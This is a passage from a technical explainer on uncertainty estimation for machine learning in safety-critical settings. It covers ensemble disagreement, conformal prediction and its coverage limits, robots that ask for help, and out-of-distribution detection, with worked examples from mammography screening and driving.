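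Small ensembles distort the split further. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic estimates are impossible with a finite number of models. If four models choose between two classes and each is completely certain, the mutual information can only be 0, 0.81 or 1 bit. When all the models are nearly certain of the same answer, the aleatoric estimate must be larger than the epistemic one. If three models give a class 100% and the fourth gives it 99%, the aleatoric estimate is about 0.020 bits and the epistemic estimate 0.005, although the only doubt comes from one model differing from the others.

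Larger networks tend to be more confident, so this limit affects them more. As Christensen and colleagues increased their networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding ensemble members raised it. A fixed threshold on mutual information may therefore stop working when engineers switch to a larger model, even if the data stay the same.

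Disagreement can also be harmless. If a robot can pass an obstacle safely on either side, half the models may choose left and half right. Switching to a backup policy whenever the models disagree would then interrupt the robot for no reason. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in a simple grid world. Its method finds the most similar familiar situation and subtracts the disagreement there from the current disagreement.

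### Can the two kinds be separated?

A system that uses aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to decide whether to take a new exposure or ask a doctor needs the two estimates to be separate. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose on images unlike the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant. But *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that the two estimates influenced each other, and that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Among the methods it compared, ensembles were best at separating the two estimates.

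Mucsányi and colleagues then tested the split at a larger scale. For all twelve methods that could produce both estimates on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78, where 1 means they ranked the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this would produce a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the two estimates captured much the same thing.

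De Jong and colleagues replied that correlation is weak evidence of failure and that changing one kind of uncertainty at a time is a better test. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty, and separately shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should mainly affect aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed because it followed the amount of data closely and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the errors from shuffled labels. The aleatoric estimate failed because it responded to the amount of data almost as strongly as to the shuffled labels.

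If that result holds generally, high disagreement is a good reason to ask a doctor, but a high aleatoric estimate doesn't show that asking one would be useless. However, the test averaged results over whole data sets, and a decision about one exam needs the split to work for that exam. The researchers also repeated the test on smaller photographs with three networks they had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and there the epistemic estimates were very small and the two kinds were almost completely mixed. Many practical systems start from pretrained weights in this way.

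The newest approach is to build datasets in which the true uncertainty is known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi (2026), took 13 real tables of data and generated target values from known random functions with known noise, so they could calculate how uncertain a learner should be at every point. Across 17 methods, rank correlations between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric. True epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were themselves correlated at 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of the plausible functions. By that standard, ordinary ensembles did not mix the two kinds more than they should, and mixing looked like a less severe problem than the 2024 benchmark had suggested.

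The study also exposed a more basic weakness. When errors are squared, the true epistemic uncertainty has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = spread of the plausible functions + (their average − the model's prediction)²

Disagreement between models estimates only the spread, not the bias. If five networks are all too small to follow a bend in the data, they may all draw the same wrong line, and their disagreement will be close to zero. Every method that Wizgall and colleagues tested tracked the spread better than the sum of spread and bias. SNGP was one of the two best methods, with a correlation of 0.65 to the sum, and an evidential network was among the worst. All the tests were regression problems on tabular data, so the ranking may not carry over to images.

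### When every model is wrong

Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the training data never gave them a reason to learn the right distinction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. An ensemble's members may all have learned the same features because those features separate cats from dogs. If the airplane has the features that indicate a dog, every member will confidently answer "dog". Starting from different random weights doesn't help, since no member has seen an airplane. Similarly, five mammogram-reading models trained mostly on Siemens images could all give a low score to a cancer on a Philips image.

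More training data of the same kind can make disagreement worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the posterior would shrink until all plausible models gave the same predictions for every input, even airplanes. Li and colleagues tested a last-layer Laplace approximation on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that as they added training images, its ability to detect unfamiliar ones fell towards that of an ordinary single network.

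Kirsch found that models disagree less as they grow, and suggests that a wide network may already act like an ensemble internally. When he divided 24 image classifiers into groups and compared the groups' average predictions, larger groups disagreed less, even on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen in training. Single networks also disagreed less as he made them wider. He recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten smaller networks from one wide one, which fits his explanation but does not prove it.

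Disagreement still helps in many tests. Hofman and colleagues found that ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting images of textures and of plants and animals outside ImageNet's classes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found mutual information the most reliable of three epistemic measures for this task, but warned that the result may depend on the kind of shift. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) explains that models are not guaranteed to disagree away from the data, because their behavior there depends on the prior over functions, meaning the kinds of function they tend to produce.

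Wizgall and colleagues show how much detection depends on the kind of shift. They trained models on white wine data and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines. Most red wines are chemically far from white wines, and an ensemble detected them with an AUROC of 0.97. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.67, still the best result, and SNGP's fell to 0.55, close to guessing. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.95, so the data did distinguish them, but the uncertainty of models trained only on white wine mostly did not reflect the difference. Dedicated detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to close this gap.

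### Fitting into a few tens of milliseconds

A car's camera that takes 20 pictures a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each. If one pass through the network takes 10 milliseconds, and passes run one after another, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Training | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | One run | 10 ms |
| Ensemble of five | Five runs | 50 ms |
| Dropout with 50 passes | One run | 500 ms |
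| Last-layer Laplace | One run and a quick fit | Slightly over 10 ms |
| SNGP | One modified run | Slightly over 10 ms |
| Evidential network | One run with a special loss | About 10 ms |

The ensemble would use all the available time, leaving none to plan or brake. Its members can run in parallel on more hardware, but that takes more memory and power. Dropout would have to use far fewer passes to fit the time available, which would make its estimate noisier. Henne and colleagues describe a substitute called variance propagation, which calculates how random noise inside the network would spread to its output. They report that a single pass gives results comparable to Monte Carlo dropout.

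Another compromise is a shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share the rest of one network. In the ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, it detected distorted photographs better than any other method that produces a distribution over predictions, including full ensembles. However, this required summarizing its predictions with a measure other than mutual information, with which it did no better than an ordinary network.

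A tight time limit matters less if the system only has to decide when to abstain on familiar inputs. Hofman and colleagues found that a single ordinary network is highly competitive at this task, so the extra computation is mainly worthwhile where unfamiliar inputs are likely. Sicking and colleagues accordingly recommend setting the requirements, including the limit on computation, before choosing a method.

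An ensemble that is too slow for the car can still be used later to choose which recorded images people should label for the next round of training. In experiments by Hofman and colleagues, total uncertainty worked at least as well for this as epistemic uncertainty, which in theory is the right guide.

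## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Calibrated scores and disagreement between models are estimates, and engineers have to test them to learn how often they are wrong. Conformal prediction turns the scores of any trained model into a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set grows with the model's uncertainty, so its size is also an estimate of that uncertainty. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains its most widely used version, split conformal prediction.

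### Finding the cut-off

Suppose a model classifies mammograms as normal, benign lump or cancer. A clinic accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 calibration cases, which are exams with known diagnoses that were not used to train the model.

1. Run the model on the 99 exams and note the probability it gives to each exam's correct class. The exam's score is one minus that probability, so a high score means a bad mistake.
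2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new exam, compute one minus the probability of each class, and put the class in the set if the result is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, a class needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. An exam with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 gets the set {normal}. An exam with 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gets {normal, benign}. An exam with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets all three classes.

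The same steps work when the answer is a number, such as a temperature. The score is then the distance between the prediction and the true value, and the set is the interval from the prediction minus the cut-off to the prediction plus the cut-off.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the 99 calibration exams and the new one are equally likely. Random draws from one population are exchangeable.

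If the clinic knew the new exam's diagnosis, it could compute the exam's score and would have 100 scores in total. Every order of these scores is equally likely, so the new score has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, at most 89 calibration scores are below it. It then can't exceed the cut-off, which is the 90th smallest calibration score, so the correct class enters the set.

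This argument makes no assumption about the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly and the sample is small. They also show that the sets are not needlessly cautious. Provided that no two scores tie,

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 99 cases, average set coverage is therefore between 90% and 91%. (It is exactly 90% here, because step 3 needed no rounding.)

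The calibration cases have to be new to the model. A model usually does better on cases it was trained on, so their scores would be too low and the cut-off too strict. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it requires retraining the model for every candidate answer to every new case.

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the prediction sets are large. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores are random noise, the sets contain just enough random classes to include the right one 90% of the time. To be useful, the method therefore still needs a model that can tell easy cases from hard ones.

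Low error rates also require a lot of calibration data. With eight calibration cases and a 10% error rate, step 3 would require the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so every set must contain every class. For an error rate of 1 in 2,000, a clinic needs at least 1,999 calibration exams before it can exclude any class.

### The luck of the calibration sample

The 90% is an average over many possible calibration samples, but a clinic draws only one. If its 99 exams happen to be easy, the cut-off will be too strict for as long as the clinic uses it. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, coverage varies across samples following a beta distribution, with parameters 90 and 10 for 99 cases and a 10% error rate. Its standard deviation is 3 points, so about two clinics in three would have coverage between 87% and 93%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

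A clinic can guard against an unrepresentative calibration sample by setting its target coverage above the level it needs. With 400 calibration cases, for example, a target of about 89% gives 99% confidence that the true coverage is at least 85%.

### When the average hides a group

The main weakness of conformal prediction is that it guarantees only average coverage. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the easy nine-tenths of cases but only 45% of the hard tenth. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee even though the sets miss the right answer in 55% of the hard cases.

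Rare classes have the same problem. Because so few women have cancer, a program that gives everyone the set {normal} has over 99% coverage but misses every cancer.

A patient would want the guarantee to hold for someone with exactly her measurements x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem that rules this out. If measurements vary continuously, any method that meets this condition for every possible population must produce intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient. This is because no calibration case is exactly like the new one. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, the new patient could be an exception, so the interval has to allow for any outcome.

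Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use sets that miss only 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one such subgroup, at most 5% of its cases are missed. But 99.5% intervals are usually much wider than 95% ones, and they proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

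Practical remedies guarantee coverage for fewer groups. A clinic can name the groups that matter and find a separate cut-off for each, which guarantees 90% coverage within each group. This requires more data, because a clinic that collects exams at random needs about 990 to get 99 calibration exams from a scanner that takes a tenth of the images.

Calibrating by class works similarly. Nobody knows the new exam's true class, so the program tests each candidate class against that class's own cut-off. This guarantees that "cancer" is in the set for 90% of the women who have cancer. But at 7 cancers per 1,000 exams, finding 99 cancers would take about 14,000 randomly chosen exams.

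Another option is to change the score. The score in step 1 gives the smallest sets on average if the model's probabilities are accurate, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative that adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one. This usually spreads the errors more evenly, but it doesn't guarantee the error rate for any particular group.

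### Reweighting the cases after a shift

If new cases come from a different population than the calibration cases, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. It gives each calibration case a weight w(x), which is how common such inputs are in use divided by how common they were in calibration. The cut-off is the smallest score for which the calibration cases at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight.

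Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system for reading MRI scans. Half the calibration patients are infants and half are adults, but only 5% of the patients in deployment are infants. Each infant's calibration scan is therefore weighted by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each adult's by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals averaged 90.2% coverage on similar cases. On a test set with a deliberately altered mix of inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%.

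Coverage varied more between splits after weighting, because the cut-off then depends on effectively fewer cases. A common formula for the effective number of cases is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each case. This gives about 55 for the 100 patients in the MRI example.

Tibshirani and colleagues knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights, which takes many unlabelled cases from the new population. Weighting also can't help with kinds of input that are missing from the calibration data, such as exams from a Philips scanner when all the calibration exams came from other scanners.

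*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls weighting the standard tool for covariate shift. It derives guarantees for the particular calibration sample an engineer has. Simple bounds of this kind depend on the largest weight. In one example, a small group has a weight of about 21 and everyone else has a weight near 1. Such a bound would treat the whole calibration set as if it were about 21 times smaller.

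For slow drift, engineers can give older cases less weight, for example 1% less for each step back in time. Coverage then falls short by an amount that depends on how much the heavily weighted cases differ from the present one, and nobody knows that difference exactly. At that rate of decay, even an endless record provides only about as much information as 200 equally weighted cases.

### Adjusting the error rate as results arrive

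A system that soon learns the right answer to each case can correct itself without knowing what has changed. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, updates one number after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used to set the cut-off at step t, and γ controls how much αₜ changes at each step. The term errₜ is 1 if the right answer fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès used a target of 10% and γ = 0.005. Each miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes, an error rate of 10%.

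This works for any sequence of data. If αₜ falls below zero, the set includes every answer, misses become impossible and αₜ rises again. It can't run away upwards either, because above 1 the set is empty and every case is a miss. From these limits Gibbs and Candès derived a bound on the difference between the average error over T steps and the target:

| average error − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

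With their settings and α₁ = 0.1, the right side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps the average could still be off by up to 18 percentage points, and guaranteeing a difference of at most one point takes about 18,000 steps.

Results are usually much better than the worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over two-year windows. With a fixed error rate, coverage strayed far from 90% for four of the stocks, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

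Correct coverage on average over the long run doesn't guarantee coverage at any particular moment. A car whose prediction sets contain the true answer for 54 minutes of each hour and miss it for the other six has 90% coverage, but it could crash in those six minutes. A program could even reach 90% by outputting every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

The correction also comes only after errors. To bring αₜ from 0.10 down to 0.01 at 0.0045 per miss, the system has to be wrong at least 20 times. A larger γ speeds this up but makes αₜ swing more, so the sets vary between needlessly large and too small. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) finds that most existing methods still adapt slowly and proposes a faster one.

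Gibbs and Candès proved some results about coverage at individual steps. However, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), which extends their method, points out that much of their theory assumes a fixed forecasting model and a fixed reference set of scores, though both should change when the distribution shifts.

A simpler obstacle in screening is that the update requires the right answer after each prediction, and a missed cancer may take years to appear.

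### Limiting other kinds of error

So far an answer has been either in the set or not, but some mistakes are partial. A program that outlines polyps in images of the gut may miss a few pixels of a polyp or most of it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that limits the average size of such mistakes.

The engineer chooses a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, for instance by marking more pixels as polyp. Let R(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration cases and B the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest λ for which

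(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 99 cases, a largest loss of 1 and a 10% limit, the average calibration loss must be at most 9.09%. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, that allows 9 misses, so the cut-off is again the 90th smallest score.

For the polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The limit applies to the average, so the program could still miss an individual polyp completely.

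The loss also has to be monotone, meaning it never rises as λ rises. Many useful measures are not monotone, including the share of cancers among the exams that a clinic clears. A stricter limit clears fewer exams, but if it removes mostly healthy women from the cleared group, the share of cancers in that group goes up. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that for losses that are not monotone, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum whatever limit the engineer sets.

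Their fix replaces the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system far too cautious if the loss fluctuates a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a monotone loss makes the procedure stable, which roughly means that leaving out one case hardly affects the result. The second shows that stability gives the guarantee. Other stable procedures can therefore have a guarantee too, even if their loss is not monotone.

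### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early use of prediction sets to control a machine's actions. In one example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model suggests four next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select which options go in the set. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

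Multi-step tasks break exchangeability because each action affects the robot's next observation. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole task as one calibration case. Its score depends on the lowest probability that the model assigned to the correct option at any step. The resulting cut-off applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the entire task.

They tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

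| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with help | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

The plans met their targets in both tests, but the robot needed help in most trials. In the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can perform the chosen action, and that the person answers truthfully.

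The guarantee also applies to all tasks together, including those in which a person chose the action. In the kitchen, the robot acted without help in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a trial without help, the robot was wrong in about 40% of those trials. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would expose such a high error rate.

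A weaker language model makes the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, the plans still met the 85% target, but the rate of help rose from 67% to 86%. (They ran this comparison without the physical robot.)

Later work aims to reduce the number of requests for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets after calibration, and reports fewer requests than the methods it was compared with. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) keeps the calibration step unchanged and learns a better score from the robot's situation. The method runs on a small onboard computer that uses less than 30 watts.

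KnowNo's planner worked from a text description of the scene. Newer systems apply conformal prediction to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), such a model judges which of several actions fits the instruction, and the prediction set helps determine whether the robot should act, ask or learn. *CPNav* (2026) uses prediction sets to choose where a robot should go as it searches for an object in an unfamiliar building. The guarantee extends to new buildings only if they are exchangeable with the ones used for calibration, so a robot calibrated in flats may not keep its error rate in a warehouse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is also less plausible when a system makes a sequence of decisions.

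Conformal prediction can also be used to trigger an alarm while a robot is moving. *FailureSpot* (2026) computes a failure score at every moment for robots controlled directly by a neural network. It uses successful runs to find how high the score normally gets at each stage of a task, and raises the alarm when a new run's score exceeds that limit. The chosen error rate therefore limits false alarms on successful runs but not the number of missed failures, which depends on how well the score separates failures from successes.

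*FailureSpot* sets its limits using tasks that the detector has already seen, but its tests include new ones, so even the false-alarm rate may change. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this problem by adding altered situations to both training and calibration. This can prepare the alarm for changes that resemble the alterations, but engineers have to think of the alterations first.

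## Recognising cases outside the model's range

Calibrated probabilities and prediction sets describe cases like the ones engineers used to fit them. For other cases a system needs a scope check, which could test at least four things:

- whether the case meets the written operational design domain
- whether the input resembles the training data
- whether the model's internal representation of the input contains the features its predictions rely on
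- whether the model has performed well on similar cases

These tests can give different results. The Philips mammograms in the Swiss study met the written conditions, but a comparison with the training images might have identified them as unusual. The network probably detected the features it uses in many of them, since the software still flagged most of the cancers. But only past results from the same scanner would have shown that the software was missing a third of the cancers.

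### Checking the written conditions

Checking the written conditions needs no machine learning. Engineers list the conditions and their limits, such as the country, the heaviest rain or the make of scanner. For each condition, they choose a source of information other than the model, such as a GPS receiver, a rain sensor or the label a scanner attaches to its files. A small program compares each reading with its limit and reports any violation.

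Such rules need few resources and are easy to explain, but they cover only conditions that someone anticipated and a sensor can measure. A robotaxi can be on an approved road in approved weather, yet in a lane that a construction crew has just closed. The readings can also be wrong. Hodge and colleagues mention a temperature module designed for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit. An upper limit of 50 degrees would flag a reading of 68 on a mild day but miss a reading of 40 on a cold one.

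Rules that test one condition at a time also miss new combinations of conditions. If the training images show rain only by day and night only in dry weather, a rainy night passes both the weather rule and the time-of-day rule, although no training image shows one. Such rules also cannot reveal that the model failed to learn a particular traffic sign. Hodge and colleagues say this can happen when engineers choose the training settings that give the best overall score.

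The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts its guidance on machine learning with written operating conditions. In the 2024 version, EASA asks developers to define these conditions twice, once for the whole system and again in more detail for the machine learning component. The detailed definition guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that developers get little help in moving from the system definition to the component definition.

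The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a person or act under a person's oversight, not systems that act unsupervised. EASA also said it would not initially accept machine learning in aircraft components at the two highest levels of criticality. The rules are still changing. EASA (2026) lists draft specifications from November 2025 and a proposed new version of the guidance from June 2026.

### Distance from the training data

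Chemists compared new cases with training data long before this became a topic in deep learning. Their toxicity models use descriptors, which are numbers such as a compound's weight or fat solubility. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on principles for validating such models, one of which calls for a defined applicability domain.

The simplest domain is a range for each descriptor, which has the same trouble with combinations as the rainy night. A common alternative is the compound's leverage:

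h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x lists the new compound's descriptors, and each row of X lists those of a training compound. Leverage grows as a compound moves away from the middle of the training set. It grows fastest in directions where the training compounds vary little, so it can flag unusual combinations of descriptor values. A common warning limit is 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of training compounds. With 6 coefficients and 120 compounds, the limit is 0.15. Leverage doesn't account for gaps within the training set, so a compound that falls in one can still have low leverage.

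Environmental scientists have a similar problem when they map something like soil carbon for a whole continent from a few hundred field sites. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a method in 2021 for finding a map's "area of applicability":

1. Put the predictors, such as rainfall and altitude, on a common scale and multiply each by its importance to the model.
2. For each place on the map, find the training site with the most similar predictors. Divide the distance between their predictors by the average distance between training sites.
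3. Compute the same index for each training site, but compare it only with sites from other parts of the data in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on some parts and tests it on the rest.
4. Take the highest of these values, ignoring outliers, as the limit. Places above it are outside the area.

A place inside the limit is no further from the training data than the test sites were in cross-validation, so the cross-validation error should roughly apply to it. The weighting is more questionable, because if all the training sites are in lowlands, the model may learn to ignore altitude, and the index will then give altitude little weight when it compares those sites with a mountain.

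### Detectors for neural networks

Comparing images pixel by pixel says little about whether they show similar things, so most distance detectors compare a network's internal features. A standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Engineers compute the average features μ_c for each class c and the covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together within classes. For a new image with features f, the squared distance to the nearest class is:

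d² = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Developers run the detector on familiar images held out from training and set the threshold at, say, the distance that 95% of those images stay below. Another version of the detector measures the distance to the nearest training images. Neither version helps if the network represents an airplane with the features of a dog, as in the example by Li and colleagues.

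Score-based detectors use only the network's output. The simplest uses the highest softmax probability as its score, but softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, −1 and −3. The energy score keeps the size by taking the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which is 4.14 for the first set and 1.14 for the second. A low value suggests weak evidence for every class. These detectors add very little computation, but they can miss an unfamiliar image that produces large logits. Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a score, but it requires running several networks.

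Density detectors can miss unfamiliar images, although they seem the most principled kind of detector. Engineers train a second model to estimate how probable each possible image is, and flag the improbable ones. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

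The house-number images get a high density partly because they are smoother, so their pixel values lie closer to the middle of the range in the training set. A high density at a point also doesn't mean that cases occur near it. If 1,000 independent quantities each follow a bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are exactly average. But the small deviations add up, so a typical case lies about 32 standard deviations from that point (the square root of 1,000), and practically no case comes close to it. An image can therefore be near such a peak and look like nothing in the training set. One remedy, from Jie Ren and colleagues in 2019, is to divide the density by that of another model that captures only background statistics, which helps if the background caused the problem.

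Out-of-distribution detection also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that it is not learnable in general, meaning that no method is guaranteed, given enough familiar data, to come arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it whatever the unfamiliar cases turn out to be. The problem is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar cases can look alike. Suppose a few familiar cases fall in some region. If many unfamiliar cases fall there too, the best detector flags the region, and if they all fall elsewhere, it accepts the region. The training data are identical in both situations, so no method can choose correctly in both. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap, and the detector can draw any boundary. Useful detectors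 are still possible, but each depends on some assumption about what unfamiliar cases look like.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) point out that engineers can collect a representative sample of cases inside the scope but not of everything outside it. Engineers can therefore measure a general detector's false-alarm rate and compare detectors on chosen examples, but they cannot measure how often a detector recognises out-of-scope cases overall. Kläs and colleagues recommend these detectors as a last line of defence and leave them out of the numerical safety argument.

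### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, generously, that we do know the detection rate. A detector flags 95% of out-of-scope cases and 5% of in-scope cases, and one case in 1,000 is out of scope. The expected results for 100,000 cases are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope (100 cases) | 95 | 5 |
| In scope (99,900 cases) | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. This is already a very good detector, with an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

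The detector is still useful because it lowers the risk that an unflagged case is out of scope from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. Whether that is worth the false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A clinic that clears most exams automatically can easily send an extra 5% to a doctor. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, because a camera taking 20 images a second would cause about one false alarm a second. Adding detectors increases the false alarm rate. Four independent detectors with a 5% rate each would together flag about 19% of in-scope cases.

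### Comparing a whole window of inputs

A lasting change is easier to detect than a single odd case. If a clinic installs an unfamiliar scanner, the detector above would flag about 47 of its first 50 exams, compared with two or three of 50 from a familiar one. SafeML, a method that Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, develop further, uses this by comparing a whole window of recent inputs with the training data:

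1. Choose the features to compare and store their values for the training data.
2. Collect recent inputs until there are enough for a reliable comparison.
3. For each feature, draw two curves, one for the training data and one for the window, that show the share of inputs at or below each value. Measure the distance between the curves.
4. Average the distances over the features, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

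One possible measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the curves. If 50% of the training images and 80% of the images in the window have a brightness below 100, the distance is at least 0.3.

Farhad and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a curve that converts the distance into an expected share of wrong answers. They fitted the curve on windows of 50 traffic sign images, using fog and frost effects to produce different error rates. On new images with the same effects, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version flagged 11 windows, none of them wrongly, and missed one in which the network got more than half the signs wrong. With frost and snow, it flagged 14 windows, 7 of them wrongly, and missed three. With two kinds of blur, it flagged 13 windows, 5 of them wrongly, and missed none. The curve therefore carried over only partly to effects it had not been fitted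 on.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates the score on ten windows from each of several image collections. For a traffic sign model, traffic signs scored 0 to 0.11 and house numbers scored 0.88 to 1.00. For a model that detects people in everyday photographs, street scenes from another collection scored 0.43 to 0.47. The scores separate the collections cleanly. But street scenes are full of people, and the demonstration does not compare the predicted error of over 40% with the detector's actual error on these scenes.

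SafeML checks images in windows, so it can't protect against a single odd case. In a window of 50, one strange image can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by at most 0.02. SafeML can also raise an alarm when every image is familiar but the mix is unusual, as on a road with many stop signs. Because it compares features one at a time, it misses changes that appear only in combinations of features.

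### Looking for the features a prediction needs

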